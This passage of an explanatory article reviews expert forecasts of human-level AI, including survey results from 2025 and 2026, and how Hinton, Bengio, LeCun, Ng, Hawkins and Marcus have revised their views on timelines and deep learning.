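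The experts' forecast implies an even chance of human-level AI by around 2057, not 2050. The forecast leaves out the 20 percent chance that it does not happen this century, so an overall chance of 50 percent corresponds to 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5 percent, of the remaining cases. The experts put 50 percent of those cases before 2050 and 75 percent before 2065, and 62.5 percent is halfway between the two. This estimate is rough because medians of different people's answers do not combine exactly.

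The institute revised an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics noticed that its wording confused two kinds of forecast. The institute had asked what share of the panel would later choose a given scenario of AI progress as the best description of events, which differs from the probability of that scenario. For example, someone certain that a quarter of the panel will choose rapid progress may still see almost no chance that most of them will.

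None of these dates shows whether researchers expect deep learning to be the method that succeeds. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society, came closer to asking this for a panel report published in March 2025. Of 475 respondents, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports Marcus less than it seems to, because "current approaches" meant the methods of the day, and someone who expects a better kind of deep network to succeed could have given the same answer. Hinton's side had also called for better algorithms in 2013.

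A smaller poll by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 produced a similar split. Of the 103 researchers questioned, 52.4 percent thought AGI would take a fundamental discovery, 26.2 percent thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4 percent thought they were enough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6 percent thought superintelligence would take a breakthrough.

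In the same poll, 22.3 percent said that AGI already existed. This was more than the share who thought current methods were sufficient, so at least a few respondents believed AGI had arrived without being sure that existing methods could produce it. The poll defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much easier to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. Some of the disagreement between respondents who said AGI already existed and forecasts of 2050 is therefore about definitions, as it was in 2013.

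### Where the participants stand now

Hinton and Bengio have changed their forecasts the most. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he told the New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer thought so. In August 2025 he called five to twenty years a reasonable bet. Language models had impressed him, particularly one's ability to explain why a joke was funny. He had also come to think that digital networks have an advantage over brains because identical copies can learn from different data and then share their weights.

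Hinton's shorter-term forecasts give some reason for caution. According to Marcus in The Gradient, Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and in 2025 Hinton conceded that he had spoken too broadly. He had also hoped for a program that could describe what happens in a video, which arrived some years later than he had wanted.

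Bengio told the Senate in July 2023 that human-level AI could be a few years or a couple of decades away. The capabilities of ChatGPT and its successors had surprised him, and although he still saw gaps in their reasoning, he no longer felt confident that closing them would take long. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. He and Hinton had long believed that neural networks would succeed, but they changed their minds about how soon this would happen and whether people should welcome it.

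LeCun still has faith in deep learning, but not in language models. At Davos in January 2025 he predicted that a new kind of system would replace language models within three to five years, because they lack an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, and the ability to reason and plan. He favours networks that learn from video to predict what will happen next. Two months later he suggested that human-level AI might come within a decade or so if this work went well, sooner than the "decades" he had estimated in 2017.

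In 2024 Ng still thought that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can do was many decades away. He has become more enthusiastic about what existing systems can do for businesses, but he regards most talk of AGI as hype.

Hawkins has changed his theory of the brain more than his opinion of deep learning. In a December 2024 white paper, he and his colleagues Viviane Clay and Niels Leadholm acknowledged that larger networks had brought rapid progress, but argued that such systems still coped poorly with varied real environments. They argued that a machine should learn as people do, by moving around and sensing the results.

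Marcus also still thinks, much as he did in 2012, that AI needs symbol manipulation and explicit models of the world as well as neural networks. He has been more willing than most to test this view. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI systems would manage at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, and watching a new film well enough to follow the plot and know when to laugh.
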